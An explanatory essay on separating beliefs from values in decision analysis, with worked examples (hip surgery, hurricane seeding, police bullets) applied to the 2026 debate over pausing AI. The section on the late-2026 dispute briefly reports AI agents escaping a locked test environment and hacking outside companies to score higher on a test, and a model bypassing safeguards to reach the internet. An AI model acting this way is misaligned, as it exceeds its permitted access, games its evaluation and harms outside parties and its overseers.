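# Separating Probabilities from Values in Disputes over AI Strategy

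## Beliefs, values and the dispute over pausing AI

People who disagree about what to do may disagree about how likely the possible outcomes are, or about how good or bad those outcomes would be. In decision analysis, a method for making hard choices under uncertainty, people make these two judgements separately and then combine them by arithmetic. People arguing about artificial intelligence (AI) seldom separate them. In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, the philosopher Richard Chappell wrote that when other philosophers confidently dismiss the risk from AI, he usually cannot tell whether they think the risk is negligible or think people should ignore it even though it is not. He called the first disagreement empirical and the second decision-theoretic.

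Chappell argued that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives within five years. Since nobody can be confident that humanity would long survive it, he thinks a 1% chance of such a technology within a decade is enough to justify research and precautions. A commenter on the post put the chance for any single decade well below 1%, because current language models lack abilities that superintelligence would need. The commenter added that even at 1% the work would be a poor use of money, since companies and governments already attend to the risk and nobody can usefully study the safety of a technology that does not exist. Much of this objection about money is another belief, about whether acting would help, although it resembles a point about decision theory. Beliefs of this kind matter a great deal in the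 dispute over pausing AI.

### Credence, utility and the break-even probability

A person's *credence* in a claim is their degree of belief in it, written as a probability between 0 and 1. A *utility* is a number for how good an outcome is by the person's own values, measured by their choices between gambles. Suppose Anna has a painful hip and a surgeon offers to replace it. She sets full health at 100 and death at 0. If she would be equally content with her hip as it is or with a 90% chance of full health and a 10% chance of death, life with the bad hip has a utility of 90. By the same test, she gives 60 to a failed operation, which would leave her in constant severe pain.

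The *expected utility* of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. Anna's credence that the operation will fail is 0.10, so surgery has an expected utility of 0.90 × 100 + 0.10 × 60 = 96. Keeping the hip gives her 90, so she should have the operation. Her *break-even probability* is the credence in failure at which the two options have equal expected utility. If p is the probability of failure, surgery has an expected utility of 100 − 40p, which equals 90 when p is 0.25. Anna should have the operation as long as she thinks the chance of failure is less than one in four.

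Two other patients, Boris and Clara, have the same offer and agree with Anna about how bad a failed operation would be. Both decline.

| | Credence that surgery fails | Utility of the hip as it is | Expected utility of surgery | Break-even probability | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.10 | 90 | 96 | 0.25 | Operate |
| Boris | 0.10 | 98 | 96 | 0.05 | Decline |
| Clara | 0.40 | 90 | 84 | 0.25 | Decline |

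Someone who knew only that Boris and Clara had both refused the operation could not tell that their reasons differed. A record showing that 50 of the surgeon's last 500 hip replacements failed would give Clara a good reason to change her mind. It would not give Boris a reason to change his, because he already believes the failure rate is 10% and refuses because his hip bothers him less than Anna's bothers her.

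### Where the separation comes from

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, showed in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability" how to measure a person's credences and utilities from their preferences. He started with a proposition whose truth the person does not care about in itself. If they are equally willing to bet for or against it, their credence in it must be one half. He then used their preferences among gambles on that proposition to construct a scale of utilities, and used the utilities to work out their credences in other propositions. The statistician Leonard Savage supplied a full set of axioms in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) and proved that anyone whose preferences obey them chooses as if they were maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities.

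Ramsey and Savage inferred beliefs and values from choices. Howard Raiffa at Harvard and Ronald Howard at Stanford, who built the applied field of decision analysis in the 1960s, instead asked people for their probabilities and utilities in separate questions, then calculated the choice from the answers. Analysts call this structured questioning *elicitation*. For example, a hospital can use it to get probabilities from surgeons and utilities from patients.

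Separating beliefs from values appeals to people in a dispute because evidence can settle only differences in belief. They can look for a *crux*, a question whose answer would change somebody's view, when they differ in belief, but they will have to bargain or vote when they differ in values. Evidence about AI rarely settles a disagreement as easily as the surgeon's record does, though. Another participant in the discussion under Chappell's post conceded that the sceptic probably had most of the relevant evidence already, and that how to evaluate it was not obvious.

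### The dispute in late 2026

A *pause* is a deliberate delay in developing or deploying more capable AI systems, by one developer or by many. Governments, companies and their critics disagree about whether to have one, how long it should last, and when a finished system is safe enough to deploy. The argument became much less hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused training. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adjust, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

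On 28 July, employees of the leading AI developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signers. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signers saw a real risk that automated AI research would advance capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They said competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development.

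They did not ask for a pause, and they do not agree among themselves, as The Decoder pointed out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. People can make such a request together without sharing credences or utilities. The option to slow down later has some value for anyone whose credence in disaster might one day rise past their break-even probability. But Mowshowitz granted in a later post, *The Pacing of the Frontier*, that the tools would give some group of people collective control over the course of events, and that there are reasons to worry about that.

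In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project uses "pacing" to mean moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified capability level. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Under the broad definition above, a six-week delay by one company is still a pause, and some of the public dispute about the word is only about how long the pause would last.

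In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that the July break-in had persuaded him that a swarm of agents that was more capable but no better behaved could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement.

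In the same essay he explained that he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because developers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of that time. Now, he argued, a year or two spent on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk. He had thus changed his mind partly about how dangerous AI is and partly about what a delay would achieve. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. In a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws had pressed them to do so, calling coordinated pacing likely the only mechanism that could prevent a catastrophe.

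President Donald Trump rejected the idea within two days. *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reports him saying that "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a different argument, that whoever wins with AI wins. The first argument implies that he thinks catastrophe is unlikely. The second is mostly about stakes, and *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) connects it with his view of AI as a contest between the United States and China.

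Either argument alone could support Trump's position. Someone who is sure the warnings are false can reject a pause without any opinion about China. Someone who takes the warnings seriously may still reject a pause if they think it would give China the lead and consider that nearly as bad as the catastrophe. Trump's public remarks do not show which argument matters more to him, so it is hard to say what evidence, if any, would change his mind. The commentator Bill O'Reilly said in an interview that Trump believes China would weaponise AI and dominate the world. But O'Reilly did not fully understand why Trump seemed less concerned about the dangers of the technology itself, as IBTimes UK reported in *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026).

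Trump has accepted some safeguards. On 29 September he and leading technology executives agreed on voluntary safety standards that included independent audits. In November he said that he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, would do "some joint guardrails" on AI, but he offered no specifics, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). Most of the American public disagrees with him about the pace of AI. In an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults in late September (also described by IBTimes UK), 64% said that AI was developing too quickly. That figure mixes beliefs and values too, since respondents might have answered this way out of fear of extinction or fear for their jobs.

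Meanwhile, the companies acted on their own. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and gained internet access. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first long stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that he presented the delay as a precaution, not a response to an incident. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. According to The Business Times, in *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and to let the government halt development temporarily. The newspaper judged that Democratic victories in the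 midterm elections had made safety legislation more likely.

Yet Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. His position therefore depends on that belief about safety, which Mowshowitz disputes. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), Mowshowitz accepts that careless developers can make the risk much worse, but he considers even Anthropic's standard of care "woefully inadequate".

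Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own OpenAI essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and wrote that they would rather never build it than surrender humanity's control over its future. This statement of values ranks two outcomes but does not specify how large a chance of losing control they would accept for the benefits, a number needed to decide whether to train or deploy the next model.

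Other people want much more than pacing. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, over 50,000 people signed it. They would lift the ban only once there is broad scientific consensus that development will proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. New evidence could produce the scientific consensus, but public support also depends on what people want, so even a proof of safety would not guarantee it.

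### P(doom) and the effect of a pause

Participants in these arguments often reduce their beliefs to one number, informally called *P(doom)*, which is the probability they assign to AI causing an existential catastrophe. Some define such a catastrophe as human extinction, while others include any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Definitions of P(doom) also differ in the period they cover, so two people who both say 10% may be estimating the probability of different events.

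Even a well-defined P(doom) is not enough to decide whether to pause. Amodei objects to describing AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because what developers and governments do changes the odds. One can accept this objection without sharing his optimism. Deciding whether to pause requires comparing the probability of catastrophe with a pause to the probability without one. Suppose Dana has a P(doom) of 20% and thinks a one-year pause would leave it at 20%, because rivals abroad would carry on. Emil has a P(doom) of 5% and thinks the same pause would lower it to 2%. If they see the same downsides to pausing and think catastrophe equally bad, Emil has the stronger reason to support the pause, even though Dana's P(doom) is four times as high.

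The gap between the two probabilities also depends on who pauses and for how long. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Such a delay gives Anthropic time to improve the security and alignment of its next model, but it does much less for the security and alignment of models from competitors who keep training. Dana could therefore support an enforceable pause by every developer while seeing little point in a pause by one.

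## How decision analysts elicit beliefs and values separately

Anna could decide about her hip with a few numbers she supplied on the spot. People facing larger decisions often have no numbers ready, so decision analysts spend more time asking questions than doing arithmetic. Howard and Matheson (1984) complain in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* that people mistake the decision tree for the whole method. In their experience, most of the effort goes into finding the right problem and interpreting the results.

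An analyst first lists the options, the uncertain events that affect how they turn out, and the possible outcomes, then defines each event so that an outsider could say whether it happened. Analysts check these definitions by imagining a clairvoyant who knows the future but will not guess what a vague question means. "The price of wheat in 1974" fails this test because the clairvoyant would have to ask which wheat, on what date and at which exchange. A definition that gave those details, such as the closing price of durum wheat in Chicago on a given day, would pass. Many casual statements of P(doom) fail because they leave out the time limit or how large a part AI must play in the catastrophe.

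### Eliciting probabilities

Carl Spetzler and Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein, of the Stanford Research Institute, developed a five-stage interview for eliciting probabilities, and Howard and Matheson reprint their description of it. The expert gives no probabilities until the fourth stage. In the first stage, motivating, the analyst explains the task and asks what the expert stands to gain or lose by the answer. A sales manager, for example, may forecast low so that the actual figures look good. In the second, structuring, the analyst and expert define the quantity in whatever unit the expert finds natural. In the third, conditioning, the analyst asks what the expert is basing the judgement on. This brings out starting points that may have too much influence, such as last year's sales, and unstated assumptions, such as that there will be no war or major strike.

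The fourth stage, encoding, begins with the highest and lowest values the expert thinks plausible. Since people tend to give too narrow a range, the analyst asks for scenarios that would lead to values outside it. The analyst then uses a probability wheel, a disc with a red sector, a blue sector and a fixed pointer, and asks whether the expert would rather bet that next year's production will stay below a certain level or that the pointer will land on red. The analyst changes the size of the red sector until the expert is indifferent between the two bets. If red then covers 30% of the disc, the expert's credence that production will stay below that level is 0.3. After repeating this for enough production levels, the analyst draws a curve through the answers. In the last stage, verifying, the analyst tests the curve by offering pairs of bets that should be equally attractive if the curve is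 right.

The wheel works only for probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, because people cannot easily compare slivers of a disc. For rarer events, the analyst can offer a bet on something like ten heads in a row from a fair coin, which has a probability of about 1 in 1,000. Chappell's 1% chance of superintelligence would need a comparison of this sort.

Spetzler and Staël von Holstein doubted the value of questionnaires because no analyst is present to notice a bias. They thought it dangerous to let even trained statisticians assign probabilities unaided. Surveys of AI researchers are usually questionnaires, which is a reason to treat their results as rough. But some biases remain even in a careful interview, especially when the expert wants a particular answer.

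### Scoring rules

An interviewer has to rely on the expert's good faith, but a *proper scoring rule* gives the expert a reason to be honest. It is a formula for scoring a forecast once the result is known, under which forecasters expect their best score when they report their true credence. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.7 scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it stays dry.

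Suppose 0.7 is her true credence. By reporting it she can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 0.9, her expected score rises to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, and if she hedges and says 0.5 it is also 0.25. In general, someone with credence p who reports q has an expected score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when q equals p.

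This argument assumes that the forecaster cares only about her expected score. Once an experimenter pays for accuracy, her attitude to risk matters as well. *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout, 2012) describes a rule that pays 1 minus the squared error. A report of 1 then earns either 1 or nothing, while a report of 0.5 earns 0.75 whatever happens, so risk-averse people shift their reports towards 0.5. In one of the paper's examples, a person with a credence of 0.30 does best by reporting 0.34, and a person with a credence of 0.70 does best by reporting 0.66. The reported probability therefore reflects part of the person's values as well as their beliefs.

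The economists tested a remedy that pays forecasters in chances to win a prize. The score sets the probability of winning $50 instead of nothing. Because there are only two outcomes, anyone who prefers $50 to nothing should want the highest probability of winning it, however much they dislike risk. The reports of people paid this way moved in the direction the theory predicted. On average, they also matched the credences the economists inferred, after correcting for risk aversion, for a second group paid in the ordinary way. The remedy still fails if the forecaster has a separate stake in the event.

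### Eliciting utilities

Analysts often get probabilities from experts and utilities from clients (Wakker and Deneffe 1996, *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*). Anna's utility for her bad hip came from the *probability-equivalent* method, in which the client compares a sure outcome with a gamble and the analyst varies the gamble's probabilities. In the *certainty-equivalent* method, the analyst fixes the gamble and varies the sure outcome. In Howard's example, someone owns the right to toss a coin for $500 and would sell it for no less than $150. On a scale where nothing is worth 0 and $500 is worth 1, $150 has a utility of 0.5 for this person.

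These two methods should agree, but in practice they give systematically different utilities. One cause is that people do not treat a stated probability of 50% as exactly 50%. Wakker and Deneffe therefore proposed a method that works even when nobody knows the probability. Suppose a patient compares two treatments for a tumour. One gives her 10 more years of life if the tumour responds and 8 if it does not. The other gives her only 5 years if it does not respond. How many years would it have to give her if the tumour does respond, for the two to be equally good? She says 14. The analyst repeats the question with 14 in place of 10, and she says 20. If p is her credence that the tumour will respond and u is her utility, her answers mean that

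p[u(14) − u(10)] = (1 − p)[u(8) − u(5)] and
p[u(20) − u(14)] = (1 − p)[u(8) − u(5)].

The right-hand sides are the same, so u(14) − u(10) equals u(20) − u(14). Going from 10 years to 14 is worth as much to her as going from 14 to 20. The analyst has learned this about her values without knowing her credence, which cancels out as long as she keeps it the same throughout.

When Wakker and Deneffe tried this method on volunteers, people were more cautious with years of life than with money, but the utilities measured this way had a similar shape for both. The extra caution apparently came from how people handled the probabilities, and an analyst using an older method would have recorded it as a value.

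After eliciting the probabilities and utilities, the analyst calculates the expected utility of each option, then varies the inputs to see which ones would change the choice. ERDC, the research centre of the US Army Corps of Engineers, recommends this sensitivity analysis both for understanding a problem and for building confidence in the answer. If no plausible value of an input would change the choice, the parties can stop arguing about that input.

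### The decision to seed hurricanes

In the 1960s, US government scientists in Project Stormfury dropped silver iodide into hurricanes from aircraft to see whether it would weaken the winds. They seeded Hurricane Debbie twice in August 1969, and its peak winds fell by 31% the first time and 15% the second. Officials then had to consider whether to seed a hurricane heading for the coast. Howard, Matheson and North analysed the question in "The Decision to Seed Hurricanes", published in *Science* in 1972.

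They considered three hypotheses: that seeding reduces peak winds by 15% on average, that it has no effect, and that it increases them by 10% on average. Drawing on the views of meteorologists, they gave these hypotheses probabilities of 0.15, 0.75 and 0.10 before Debbie, and 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 after it. Hurricanes also strengthen and weaken naturally, so a seeded storm might get worse even if seeding works. Small changes in wind matter because a storm with 16% stronger winds does nearly twice the damage.

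| Change in peak wind before landfall | Property damage ($ million) | Probability if seeded | Probability if not seeded | Responsibility cost if seeded (share of damage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +32% | 335.8 | 0.038 | 0.054 | 50% |
| +16% | 191.1 | 0.143 | 0.206 | 30% |
| None | 100.0 | 0.392 | 0.480 | 5% |
| −16% | 46.7 | 0.255 | 0.206 | 0 |
| −34% | 16.3 | 0.172 | 0.054 | 0 |

Multiplying each damage figure by its probability gives an expected loss of $116.0 million without seeding and $94.3 million with it, including $0.25 million for the seeding itself. If only property damage matters, the government should seed.

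But a government that seeds a hurricane takes on responsibility for what the storm does next. If the storm grows stronger or turns towards another city, nobody may know whether the seeding was to blame. The analysts treated this as a separate *responsibility cost*, which they added to the damage from any seeded storm that failed to weaken. This cost raises the expected loss from seeding to $110.9 million, which is still $5.1 million less than the expected loss from leaving the storm alone.

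Rerunning their model with other inputs gives a break-even probability that seeding works, above which seeding is the better choice. If the chance that seeding makes storms worse is held at 0.02, the break-even probability is about 0.03 when only property damage counts and about 0.41 when the responsibility cost is included. Two officials who agreed completely about the meteorology could therefore disagree about seeding because one of them minded the blame more.

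The meteorology turned out to be wrong. Klima, Morgan and colleagues (2011) report in *Does It Make Sense To Modify Tropical Cyclones?* that the government ended Stormfury in 1983 because the technique was not viable and the results were not statistically significant. Most hurricanes contain too little supercooled water for seeding to work, and unseeded storms go through the same structural changes that the scientists had hoped to cause. The evidence had always been thin. In *Project Stormfury*, Weickmann reviewed the experiments and had only four seeded storms to discuss, from 1961 to 1971.

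In *Physical View of Cloud Seeding*, Tribus, a senior official at the Commerce Department, had complained that experimenters in the wider field of cloud seeding flew about half their missions without seeding, just to get randomised results. He had no objection to statistics but thought decision analysis would take better account of the expense. He had a point about the expense, but unseeded missions also show what clouds and storms do by themselves. Separating beliefs from values did not protect the analysts from a bad estimate, though it made the estimate easy to replace. If the credence that seeding works falls to nearly zero, not seeding becomes the better choice in the same table, and nobody has to reconsider the damage figures or the responsibility cost.

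### The Denver police bullet

In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard ammunition with hollow-point bullets, because they thought the standard bullet did not reliably stop an attacker. Civil liberties and minority groups objected that hollow-points caused needlessly severe wounds. Both sides brought ballistics experts, who were soon arguing about which bullet the police should carry, a question that mixes facts with values. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman separated the factual question from the value question, and described the results in "Science, Values, and Human Judgment" (1976).

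Hammond and Adelman asked city councillors, other officials and members of the groups involved to judge imaginary bullets described only by their stopping effectiveness, severity of injury and threat to bystanders. From these judgements, the researchers worked out how much weight each person gave to each property. A panel of firearms, ballistics and medical experts rated 80 real bullets on the same three scales, without saying which they preferred. The researchers then used a formula to combine the experts' ratings with the policymakers' weights.

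With equal weights on the three properties, the formula led to the choice of a hollow-point bullet that the experts had rated better than the standard one on all three. It was also less likely to cause serious injury than the hollow-point the police had asked for. The council and the other parties accepted it. This bullet would have scored higher than the standard one under any set of positive weights, so the policymakers' weights mattered only for choosing among the alternatives to the standard bullet. Much of the dispute came from both sides' mistaken belief that more stopping power had to mean worse wounds.

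### Why a pause is harder to analyse

The experts in Denver could use laboratory measurements of real bullets, and every hurricane season provides new storms, but nobody can run the next decade both with and without an AI pause. Forecasters can build a track record on shorter-term questions, such as whether a new model will pass a given test by a given date, but skill at those may not carry over to predicting catastrophe. Scoring rules are even harder to apply to forecasts of extinction, because no one would be alive to score them if it happened.

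The earlier cases also had outcome measures that the parties could accept. One used dollars of property damage, and the other used three properties of a bullet. The parties to the pause dispute would have to compare extinction with delayed medical treatments and a possible Chinese lead in AI. Each of them could in principle give utilities for these outcomes by choosing between gambles, but they do not agree on which outcomes to include.

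Denver's council could also make the decision for Denver, and the federal government controlled the seeding aircraft. A pause, however, depends on several companies and states, each with its own beliefs and values, so the analyst has no single client whose utilities can be used in the calculation.

Howard saw an ethical problem with using one person's values to decide about other people's lives. In a 1980 paper that Howard and Matheson reprint, he imagined offering someone money to take a pill with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing them. He showed how to calculate an acceptable price from the person's preferences about income and length of life. But he insisted that only that person, or an agent they had chosen, could ethically use the method, and that nobody may impose a large risk on others without their consent. By this standard, a developer would have no right to risk everyone else's lives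 without their consent, even if it had measured its own utilities perfectly.

### Do experts supply only facts?

Hammond and Adelman's division of labour assumes that experts can keep their own values out of their factual judgments. The philosopher Heather Douglas rejects the ideal of value-free science behind this assumption. She writes that by about 1980, people who used the term meant science free of "nonepistemic" values, such as moral and political ones, but accepted that these values affect which projects scientists choose and which methods they may use. She argues that these values also belong inside scientific reasoning, because scientists must decide how much evidence is enough and mistakes have harmful consequences.

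Analysts can partly avoid this problem by asking experts for probabilities instead of verdicts. But somebody still has to choose what the experts estimate. The loss figures in the hurricane study covered property and left out deaths. In Denver, a panel could have rated permanent disability separately from the risk of death, and a different bullet might then have ranked first.

One side may also find its factual claims harder to establish than the other. *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values* (Mazur, 1981) discusses a proposed "science court", where opposing experts would argue factual claims before judges. Mazur imagines someone telling the court that drinking five gallons of apple juice a year is harmful. The drink's defenders would struggle to disprove this, because it is intrinsically difficult to show that something has no effect. People who think advanced AI is safe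 would face the same difficulty in such a court. The judges could not avoid it by considering only facts, because they would first have to decide which side must prove its case.

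## A pause decision worked through with beliefs and values swapped

Anyone with a view on a pause can write it down as three numbers and see how the choice depends on each. Set the utility of a good outcome from advanced AI at 1 and the utility of catastrophe at 0. Let p be the probability of catastrophe if development proceeds, and p′ the probability after a pause. A pause costs something even when all goes well, because people wait longer for the benefits, so let c be the share of a good outcome's value that the delay takes away. Proceeding has an expected utility of 1 − p, and pausing has (1 − c)(1 − p′). Pausing is better when

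(1 − c)(1 − p′) > 1 − p, which is the same as c < (p − p′)/(1 − p′).

The right-hand side is the largest share of a good outcome's value worth giving up for the pause, and it depends only on beliefs. Emil thought a pause would lower the risk from 5% to 2%, so he should accept a delay that loses up to 3.1% of that value. Dana thought a pause would leave the risk at 20%, so she should accept no loss.

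The cost c depends mainly on values, but also on some facts. Suppose the pause lasts two and a half years. Roughly 0.8% of the people now alive die each year, so someone who cares only about them might set c at 2%. Someone who cares equally about every generation for the next few million years might set it at one in a million. These two people can agree on the length of the pause and the death rate.

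### Four combinations of beliefs and values

Greg thinks the risk from proceeding is 0.12% and the loss from delay is 2%. Farah thinks the risk is 20% and the loss is one in a million. Both believe a pause would cut the risk by a quarter. The two risk figures are forecasts from a study of people sceptical of or concerned about AI risk, but the combinations and the other numbers are illustrative. The table gives the expected utility of pausing minus that of proceeding.

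| | Delay costs 2% | Delay costs one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of 20%, or 15% after a pause | +0.033 (pause) | +0.050 (pause): Farah |
| Risk of 0.12%, or 0.09% after a pause | −0.020 (proceed): Greg | +0.0003 (pause) |

Greg is in the only cell where proceeding is better than pausing. A *belief swap* recomputes his decision with Farah's credences and his own utilities, which moves him to the cell above (+0.033). A *value swap* recomputes it with her utilities and his own credences, which moves him to the cell on the right (+0.0003). Either swap alone makes him favour a pause.

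Greg would not have to accept all of Farah's pessimism to favor a pause. With a 2% loss from delay and a pause that cuts the risk by a quarter, his break-even probability is about 7.5%. Farah's is about four in a million, and neither of them is likely to see evidence that would lower her credence that far. If they want to argue about evidence, the useful question is whether the risk is above 7.5%. Arguing about how well a pause would work is useless while Greg's credence stays where it is, because even a pause that removed all the risk would gain him only 0.12%, much less than the 2% he thinks he would lose.

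People in the two unnamed cells would both favour a pause despite having different credences and different utilities, much as Boris and Clara declined the same operation for different reasons.

### How much of the disagreement is about beliefs

The share of the gap between Greg and Farah that comes from their beliefs depends on whether we swap beliefs or values first. Greg's result is −0.020 and Farah's is +0.050, a gap of about 0.070. If we first replace Greg's beliefs with Farah's, his result rises by 0.053, which is 76% of the gap, and the change in values accounts for the other 24%. If we replace his values first, they account for 29% and beliefs account for 71%.

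The figures differ because delay only costs something if there is a good outcome to delay. The gain from a pause can be written as

(p − p′) − c(1 − p′),

where the last term multiplies a value by a probability. A delay cost of 2% takes 0.020 from Greg, who is nearly certain of a good outcome. With Farah's credences, it takes only 0.017, because she expects a good outcome after a pause just 85% of the time. The remaining 0.003 belongs to neither beliefs nor values alone, and whichever the observer swaps first gets the credit for it.

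The order of the swaps hardly matters in this example, since beliefs explain more of the gap either way, but it matters much more when the parties are further apart. Suppose Farah thinks the risk is 80%, or 60% after a pause, and Greg puts the loss from delay at 30%. Beliefs then explain 76% of the gap if they are swapped first and 40% if values are. Two observers could therefore disagree about whether the dispute is mostly about beliefs or mostly about values without either making a mistake. Averaging the two results gives a single number, but the average is a convention and does not make either description truer. It is safer to report which swaps change the choice.

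### Shapira's estimate for a very long pause

Liron Shapira, a supporter of the PauseAI movement, published a calculation of this kind to answer critics who say pause advocates ignore AI's benefits. He gave superintelligence a 50% chance of going well if it arrives by 2034, which he considered generous to optimists, and a 70% chance if it arrives in 2100, after decades of safety research. He valued a good outcome at $10²⁶, roughly the combined output of a trillion present-day Earths. He valued the deaths and suffering that superintelligence could have prevented during the 66-year delay at up to $10²⁴. He put the cost of catastrophe at $10¹⁸, which is negligible beside the other figures.

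The expected value of proceeding is about $5 × 10²⁵, and that of waiting is about $7 × 10²⁵. In the notation above, p is 0.5, p′ is 0.3 and c is 0.01. The pause is worthwhile for any c below about 29%, so it wins easily here. Shapira invited readers to try their own numbers but did not think any reasonable choice would change the conclusion.

One commenter objected that civilisation might permanently collapse during a pause. The commenter also denied that a future run by AI systems with alien goals would be worth nothing, even if they filled the universe with something as pointless to humans as paperclips. Shapira doubted that the chance of collapse would affect the result. He concluded that their main disagreement was over the value of the AI-run future, and granted that someone who thought such a future good could use the same formula to justify rushing.

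The value of an AI-run future changes the decision only if it is very high, though. Let v be its utility on the scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that delay reduces the value of either kind of future by 1%. With Shapira's probabilities, proceeding becomes better only when v is above 0.95. Someone who thought such a future half as good as a human one would still favour waiting until 2100. The risk of collapse would also change the decision by itself only if it were above 28%.

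Making both changes can be enough to reverse the choice. If v is 0.5 and civilisation has a 15% chance of collapsing before 2100, proceeding has an expected utility of 0.75 and waiting has 0.72. Greg needed only one swap to change his choice, but someone who starts from Shapira's numbers would need both changes. Shapira and the commenter therefore had reason to keep discussing the chance of collapse after finding that their values differed.

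### Bostrom's risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) starts from different values and reaches a very different result. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only the interests of people alive today, which he calls a *person-affecting* perspective. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years.

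In his simplest model, the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching gives more expected years of life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when x is below 97%. This is the pause formula with a permanent pause. Never launching removes the risk from AI, so p′ is zero, but it costs 1,360 of the 1,400 years, so c is 97%. The pause is then worthwhile only if p is above 97%.

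Bostrom's break-even probability therefore depends on a belief about medicine and on the decision to count only the years of people now living, and it doesn't measure how dangerous superintelligence is. If superintelligence would extend their remaining lives from 40 years to just 60, the break-even probability falls to 33%. Values can lower it too. Bostrom accepts that most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Some of his later models use a utility function from health economics in which additional years are worth gradually less. This function lowers the break-even probability only to about 93% when the choice is between 40 and 1,400 years.

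Using Bostrom's values with Shapira's probabilities reverses Shapira's conclusion that no reasonable numbers would favour proceeding. If we count years of life from 2034, as Bostrom does, launching in 2034 gives an average of 700 years per person, while launching in 2100 gives about 220, since most people now alive would die during the wait.

Someone with Bostrom's values could still support some pauses. A pause that cut the risk by the same amount, from 50% to 30%, would be worthwhile on his measure if it took less than about 14 years. That person would therefore want to know how quickly safety research can succeed, whereas someone with Shapira's values would need only a rough idea of the pause's length.

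Bostrom makes that question explicit in a second model, in which people choose when to launch. The risk starts at p₀ and falls continuously at a rate r as safety research advances. People die at a rate m₀ before the launch and at a lower rate m₁ after a successful one. The wait that gives the most expected years of life is

(1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. With his death rates, 1/40 a year before launch and 1/1,400 after it, the formula gives these waits:

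| Fall in risk per year of research | Best wait if risk starts at 20% | Best wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Everyone in this table has the same values. Two people who agree that the risk starts at 20% can still differ by three years on how long to wait, because one expects the risk to fall by 5% a year and the other by 20%. A short wait makes sense both when research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, because the risk soon falls. Greater optimism about research can therefore favor either a longer or a shorter wait.

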